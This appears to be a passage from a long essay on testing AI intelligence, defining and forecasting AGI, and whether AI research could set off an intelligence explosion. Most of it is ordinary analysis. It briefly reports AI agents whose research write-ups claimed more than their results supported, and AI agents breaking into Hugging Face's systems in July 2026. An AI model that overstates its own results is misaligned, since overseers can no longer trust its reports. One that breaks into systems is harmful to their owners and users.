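Language models can find shortcuts of this kind. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell describes a system that answered questions about scientific diagrams and still did well when researchers removed the diagrams. Something in the wording of the questions suggested the answers. Removing the diagrams was as simple a control as hiding the questioner's face from the horse.

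In 2026, Mitchell published six principles for testing AI, drawn from research on babies and animals: researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, run control experiments, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate competence from performance, and study failures, including their own negative results. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* applies them to her group's work. When people drew the right grid for simple ARC-style puzzles, they also stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3.

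Some of the models' other rules were wrong, and others fitted the examples but used unintended features, such as the numbers that stood for colours. Mitchell takes this as a sign that accuracy overstates how well the models reason abstractly. That is fair for the wrong rules, but less so for the rules that used the numbers. The people saw coloured squares, while the models received grids of digits in which cyan was 8 and brown was 9. Nothing in that input shows that the size of a digit is irrelevant, so the models were in effect taking a different test, and a rule based on digits may be a sensible response to it.

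#### Failures that have other causes

The opposite mistake is to treat every failure as a lack of ability. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this "auxiliary oversight". One of their examples is an experiment on nested sentences such as "The dogs that the cat near the trees watches are asleep", where the verb "are" has to agree with the distant "dogs". People did better than language models on the hardest sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those people had faced.

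Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is the tendency to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add even if its procedure differs from ours, whereas a table of memorised sums can't.

Looking for hidden competence has its own risk, since one can always invent an excuse for a failure. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell an excuse from a valid explanation. In a typical problem, if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*. Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave models problems like this with a scrambled alphabet, in which a different letter might follow *s*. People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies. Taylor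 Webb and colleagues replied that the new task required counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly.

Both explanations fit the drop in scores, but researchers can test them by letting the model use a program to do the counting. If its scores recover, counting was the obstacle; otherwise, trouble with counting doesn't explain the drop. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend examining a model's internal workings, but warn that a human-looking pattern found there may do little to produce the behaviour.

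In Beger and colleagues' puzzle experiment, all five models did 25 to 52 percentage points worse when they had to pass all five extra tests. Part of the drop comes from combining the tests, because a system that independently passed each one 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning settings, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that a model may fail when allowed little reasoning but succeed when allowed more.

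A model can formulate a rule correctly and still fail to use it. In some cases, a model wrote a correct program for a rule but failed another test of the same rule, which could reflect a gap in understanding or a problem with the format of the other test. In these cases, the model's answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. That figure is less damaging than it sounds, because a wrong answer should nearly always disagree with a correct program.

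No people took the five extra tests. Beger and colleagues expect someone who has learned a rule to be able to use it in all these ways, but they checked only that members of their team could solve the new puzzles in the standard way. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes another form of anthropocentric bias, which is holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. Without a human comparison, we can't tell whether these tests set such a standard.

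### Intelligence and moral status

People often give more moral consideration to animals that seem intelligent, such as apes and elephants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that if intelligence matters morally in itself, a highly intelligent AI could deserve consideration even if its intelligence is strange, with abilities that look nothing like ours. But they also conclude that intelligence may matter only because it usually comes with something else, such as sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. In an unfamiliar system, one may exist without the other.

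Behavior is weaker evidence of feeling when something other than feeling could produce it. A dog that avoids a hot stove has learned from pain, and its nervous system resembles ours. A language model can explain why one should avoid a hot stove because it learned from what people wrote about burns. Its explanation may be better than anything a dog could manage and still be much weaker evidence of feeling.

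An AI system's intelligence therefore doesn't establish whether it feels anything, and neither does a strange mistake. A low score on an intelligence test doesn't rule out sentience either, since an animal could feel intense pain without being able to solve any of the puzzles used in this field. Researchers would need evidence about sentience itself, and they disagree about what would count.

One possible criterion is Crane's view that having a mind requires a single point of view. He doubts that a model has one when hundreds of thousands of people are talking to it at once. This is a good reason not to treat the model as one individual, but a weaker reason to deny that each conversation has its own point of view, since many separate things can share a design.

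Familiar moral rules might not fit such beings even if they were sentient. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel considers AI persons that could divide and merge at will. If each had a vote, one could split into a thousand before an election and merge afterwards. Refusing to count the copies' votes would be unfair if they were separate persons, but counting their votes would let an AI win by dividing. Knowing how intelligent the copies were would not help to decide how many persons there were.

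## What the definition changes in AI forecasts

Many AI forecasts give a year in which machines will match people. Suppose a system scores 90, 70, 50 and 30 on four abilities, where 100 is human level, and every score rises by 10 points a year. A forecaster who calls the system human-level when its best ability reaches 100 will predict that this takes one year. A forecaster who uses the average, which starts at 60, will predict four years, and one who waits for the weakest ability will predict seven. They agree about the system's abilities and how fast it is improving, so their forecasts differ only because they define human level differently.

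An average also depends on whether points above the human level of 100 count. After four years the scores are 130, 110, 90 and 70, so the average is 100 even though two abilities are still below human level. If each score is capped at 100, the average is only 90 after four years, 95 after five and 100 after seven, when the weakest ability reaches human level.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

Shane Legg, who developed universal intelligence with Marcus Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, forecasts when two levels of AGI will arrive. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.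 By late November 2026, Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

Legg's proposed test requires a system to do all the typical human tasks. Teams with full access to its workings then search for weak points for months. The system fails if they find even one, so this target resembles the seven-year forecast above. People might well fail such a search too, since psychologists have found many illusions and reasoning errors that reliably affect them.

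Legg defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that this subtly redefines what the two had discussed in public the year before. A forecaster who loosens the definition can predict an earlier date without any change in the technology.

*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's interval would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029, so he is more optimistic than Legg about full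 AGI, even though his date is later than Legg's date for minimal AGI.

Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test". Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no human would pass, so a system could fail and still match most people at everything they do. The test would also be hard to run fairly, because later physics could get into the training data through modern editions of old books, and the testers know the answer and might hint at it. The standard is also partly the achievement of a community, since the mathematician Marcel Grossmann introduced Einstein to the geometry that the theory required.

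#### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a target that anyone can score. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it awards up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which grew out of the kind of hierarchy John Carroll found in people's test scores.

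| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about 2.4 years. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100 around the start of 2029. But if each row is extended separately, the total levels off at 77, because memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve and so stay at their current scores. Two models are too few to give much confidence in either forecast, but the choice between them matters more than any detail of the scoring.

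Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one choice among many. If knowledge, language and mathematics each counted three times as much as any other ability, GPT-5 would score 72 instead of 57. They also warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model can only score above 95 if it gets more than half marks in every ability, so Khoja and Hiscott looked at the abilities where models were weakest. They judged that ordinary engineering would fix most of these weaknesses, but that memory storage would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models.

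The definition also depends partly on how a system gets its results. A model can make up for poor long-term memory by keeping a very long record in its context, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". They consider this computationally demanding and expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Under a definition based on achievement, whatever the workaround accomplishes would count. Similarly, someone with amnesia who kept such good notes that their work never suffered would fail a memory test but still satisfy an employer.

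#### Whether AGI has already arrived

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chip company NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a similar view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It also considers which system the evidence is about, because OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about fluids. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, not of what Astra can do alone.

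Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found that researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates it to the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things, even if badly. Joscha Bach denies that current models qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Bach's standard is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, while Agüera y Arcas counts only breadth. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, used a third standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there.

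| Target | What it requires | Date or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas's AGI | Breadth, at any level of skill | Reached several years ago |
| Mollick's AGI | Matching most experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks | "Almost", November 2026 |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Tasks that most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score above 95 | More than half marks on each of ten human abilities | 50% by the end of 2028 |
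| Hassabis's AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg's full AGI | The same range, including exceptional achievements | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

Some definitions require economic results instead. *AGI*, by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, lists $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10% a year as examples. Profits depend on prices and competitors as well as what a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, if several companies released excellent systems at once, competition could eliminate their profits.

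### Brains and evolution as reference points

To predict a date, forecasters also need to estimate how far away the target is. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra used biology to do this for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, then predicted when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

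One estimate was based on a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, it does $10^{24}$ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Another was based on evolution and added up the activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons, which gives roughly $10^{41}$ operations. Cotra put most of the weight on estimates between these two, based on how much training a neural network with about the brain's computing power might need. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved that date to 2040.

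The lifetime figure was too low for the systems people built. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the brain's lifetime total, and GPT-4 could not do most of what an adult can. Cotra had expected this and given the lifetime estimate little weight. Cotra's larger error was to overestimate how much computing later systems would need. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, but in 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over six years, the slower rate reduces the requirement about fivefold and the faster one about five-hundredfold.

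Comparing training with a lifetime of brain activity also leaves out culture. A 32-year-old has learned arithmetic and writing from other people instead of inventing them, and a language model learns them from text. Neither total includes the work of the people who invented them, so the brain's total does not measure the computation needed to develop human abilities from nothing.

#### Why our own existence is weak evidence

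Evolution might still show that building intelligence is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Evolution produced human intelligence through blind variation and selection. Engineers can plan ahead and copy what already works, so it seems they should be able to produce it too, perhaps much faster.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't seem to tell us how likely that was, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had happened. Imagine a universe with $10^{20}$ habitable planets. If intelligent life evolves on one in a thousand, there are $10^{17}$ civilisations. If it evolves on one in $10^{15}$, there are still 100,000, and people in every one of them can observe that evolution produced intelligence. In the second case, evolution's success took so much luck that engineers could not count on repeating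 it.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. Under the self-indication assumption, one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. The hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily then gains a factor of $10^{12}$, because it predicts $10^{12}$ times as many civilisations. But the same rule favours any theory on which the universe has more inhabitants, even before any astronomical observations, and many philosophers find that hard to accept.

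Other animals are better evidence, because human observers could have existed on an Earth without clever crows or octopuses. Since these abilities evolved separately, evolution probably doesn't need extraordinary luck to produce them, at least once a planet has animals with neurons. Shulman and Bostrom make this point and add an argument from timing. Suppose that getting from neurons to people took several steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet lasts. On the rare planets where all the steps happened in time, they would tend to be spread evenly over the available period, with a similar gap left at the end. Earth probably has around a billion years of habitability left, but the first neurons appeared only about 600 million years ago, which doesn't leave much room for many such steps.

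The strength of the evidence from evolution depends on how we define intelligence. If intelligence means flexible problem-solving, as in James's test, it has evolved several times, and the selection effect hardly matters. If it means building up science over generations, we know of only one case, our own. Forecasters who rely on evolution to show that AI can do original research are therefore using the evidence that the selection effect distorts most.

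### One person, a company or all of science

A forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence also has to specify how many humans the AI is being compared with. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote milestones from Nick Bostrom that first compare AI with one person and later with all of humanity combined. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways of surpassing human intelligence.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing group across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, so it can solve problems that people could not, however long they had. Bostrom thought that any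 of the three could eventually invent the other two.

The same AI system can be far above human level or well below it, depending on which group of humans it is compared with. Suppose that a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that does a researcher's work at ten times human speed. Together, the copies do the work of a million researchers. That is a thousand times as many as a company with 1,000 researchers has, but only about a ninth of the world's total, which UNESCO put at nearly nine million full-time equivalents in 2018.

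This calculation also overestimates the machines. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so pooling their judgements helps less than pooling those of independent people. Shared mistakes matter less when the copies divide up a job, for example by each checking a different chemical. Speed doesn't shorten every step either. An AI can design a drug trial in seconds, but the patients still need months to recover or relapse.

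### Whether brains or civilisation drive progress

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, so improving a single brain would not start a runaway process. People design computers with the help of language, books, institutions and earlier machines, and someone who grew up alone in a jungle could not design one. Chollet therefore thought that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was wrong to compare a machine with one clever person. Civilisation does improve itself, but gradually. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet Chollet argued that science advances at a roughly steady rate because each discovery makes the next one harder.

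Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the intelligence-explosion argument, replied a month later in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that the brain makes a great difference, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home has access to human culture and still doesn't become a scientist. He also argued that the steady pace of science is weak evidence about machines that redesign themselves, because scientists' brains have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky had earlier pointed to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game after a few days of playing against itself.

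Yudkowsky and Chollet are each right, given what they hold constant. Culture makes the difference between a physicist and someone with the same brain who can barely count, while the brain makes the difference between a physicist and a chimpanzee in the same culture. It makes little sense to credit either with most of the result, just as a field's width is not responsible for more of its area than its length. Go is a favourable case for Yudkowsky because the rules are complete and a program can play millions of games without outside help. Physics and medicine need experiments, which require equipment and other people. But Chollet's argument is weaker against AI than against an isolated genius, since developers can improve the model and run many more copies of it in the same year.

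Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take Chollet's point in a different direction in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*. They do expect an explosion, but they think it will be plural and social, more like the growth of a city than the awakening of a single mind. Their evidence includes teams that combine people with AI and the conversational reasoning that Evans and other researchers found inside models such as DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that safety will require institutions for AI, with checks and balances like those of courts and markets, as well as training each model to behave well.

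That recommendation is sensible if many agents do the work, but an intelligence explosion involving many agents needn't be gradual or widely shared. A company that ran a million cooperating agents on its own computers would be a society internally, but it would look to competitors and governments much like the single powerful system that Good imagined. Bostrom's concept of collective superintelligence already allows for this, so the danger depends less on the number of minds than on who controls them.

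### AI research in late 2026

An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do AI research, which is narrower than AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Recursive AI" and say it could arrive before or after AGI. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* reported that, as of November 2026, AI agents were writing code, repairing research infrastructure and running experiments, and in some projects were proposing and testing their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

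Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from what would happen next. For the second, what matters is whether progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. In a simple model, each doubling of all the research done so far lets the same chips do $2^r$ times as much research. If $T_k$ is how long the $k$th doubling of this research capacity takes, then

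$$T_{k+1} = T_k \cdot 2^{\,1/r - 1}.$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months and $r$ is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If $r$ is one half, they take 24, 48 and 96 months. Both versions have full automation and a feedback loop, but only the first leads to an explosion. The model measures how much research a given number of chips can do, not intelligence itself, so it avoids the objection that a graph of exponential growth in intelligence has no definite quantity on its vertical axis.

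Some evidence suggests that the loop has begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Davidson treats this as strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. That seems right, because a speed-up while people still direct the work is weak evidence about $r$ once they stop.

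#### A faster fall in pretraining loss

A second piece of evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI published the loss for 13 models, all tested on the same collection of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

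AI may have caused this by speeding up research, but a more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It could then have fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the curve should flatten again, whereas a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research would keep it steep. A few more models would help distinguish the two explanations.

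The loss also measures only one kind of progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability do not show the same break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss doesn't measure. Someone who defines intelligence as prediction would therefore see a sharp turn in 2026 that wouldn't appear if they defined it as success on a range of tasks.

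This disagreement matters in practice because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using loss to set limits. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve but warned that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore keep its promise while reinforcement learning made its models much more capable.

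#### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI agents a research problem that humans had recently solved with a new training method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the solution. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups claimed more than their results supported.

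This is a single method, and the agents might have found a different good idea with more time or on another problem. It should still be weighed against the loss data, because it shows that AI can speed up a company's research considerably without being able to replace the researchers. It also fits the pattern in the mathematical results of 2026. An agent can check a proof quickly and reliably, but testing a training idea takes expensive experiments whose results are easy to misread.

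In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" of this sort between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

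Their argument applies more to some forecast targets than to others. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a new system, that delays economic growth of 10% a year, but not a high score on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. Institutions also slow some activities much more than others. An AI company can let agents write its code without anyone's permission, so organisational delays are probably shortest in AI research. Elsewhere, the delays may be long enough for AI to exceed people on every cognitive test years before most workplaces change much.

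The evidence from 2026 therefore favours the social account of how AI research is done now, since people and large numbers of agents share the work. It doesn't yet show whether better models or larger groups contribute more. A company could find out by giving half its projects a stronger model and the other half more agents, at the same total cost, and comparing the results.

### Forecasts that need no definition of intelligence

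In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Dominitz and Manski cite this as a reminder that such expectations are old. Simon's forecast was easy to check because he specified the work and gave a date. By 1980 people could see that it was wrong without having to decide whether the computers of the time were intelligent.

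Forecasts of particular tasks, costs and harms have the same advantage. Two people who disagree about AGI can still bet on whether AI will match the human training method in Owen and Bye's test by 2028, or on how much that would cost. According to AGI Society, Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten difficult tasks and consider success at eight of them strong evidence of general intelligence. The choice of eight depends on a view about intelligence, but people can forecast success at each task without sharing that view.

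Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes only if someone can score their forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. A year and a half is a short period, and company leaders may do worse when progress slows, but this record is more informative than an argument about the word "AGI".

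Dominitz and Manski apply the same approach to a problem they know well. Suppose that 60% of the people in a survey report their income, and half of these earn more than $50,000. The share of the whole group who earn more than $50,000 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the others do, to 70%, if they all do. Asking more people won't narrow this range if 40% still refuse to answer. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will handle such problems better than people do. Their reasoning is more convincing as a limit on any intelligence than as a forecast about AI. Nobody can deduce an answer that the data don't contain, but AI might be better than people at finding tax records or other data that fill the gap.

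A forecast about named tasks can miss abilities that nobody thought to list, because somebody has to choose the tasks in advance. A general concept of intelligence is useful here because language models that do well on some tests tend to do well on others. A large improvement on several familiar tasks is therefore a reason to expect unforeseen abilities on other tasks.

It would be a mistake to wait for AI to reach a threshold of general intelligence before considering its harms. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can help cause a pandemic and AI that can attack power grids or banks separately from AGI, because either could come before AGI. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, two months before executives began to argue about whether AGI had arrived.
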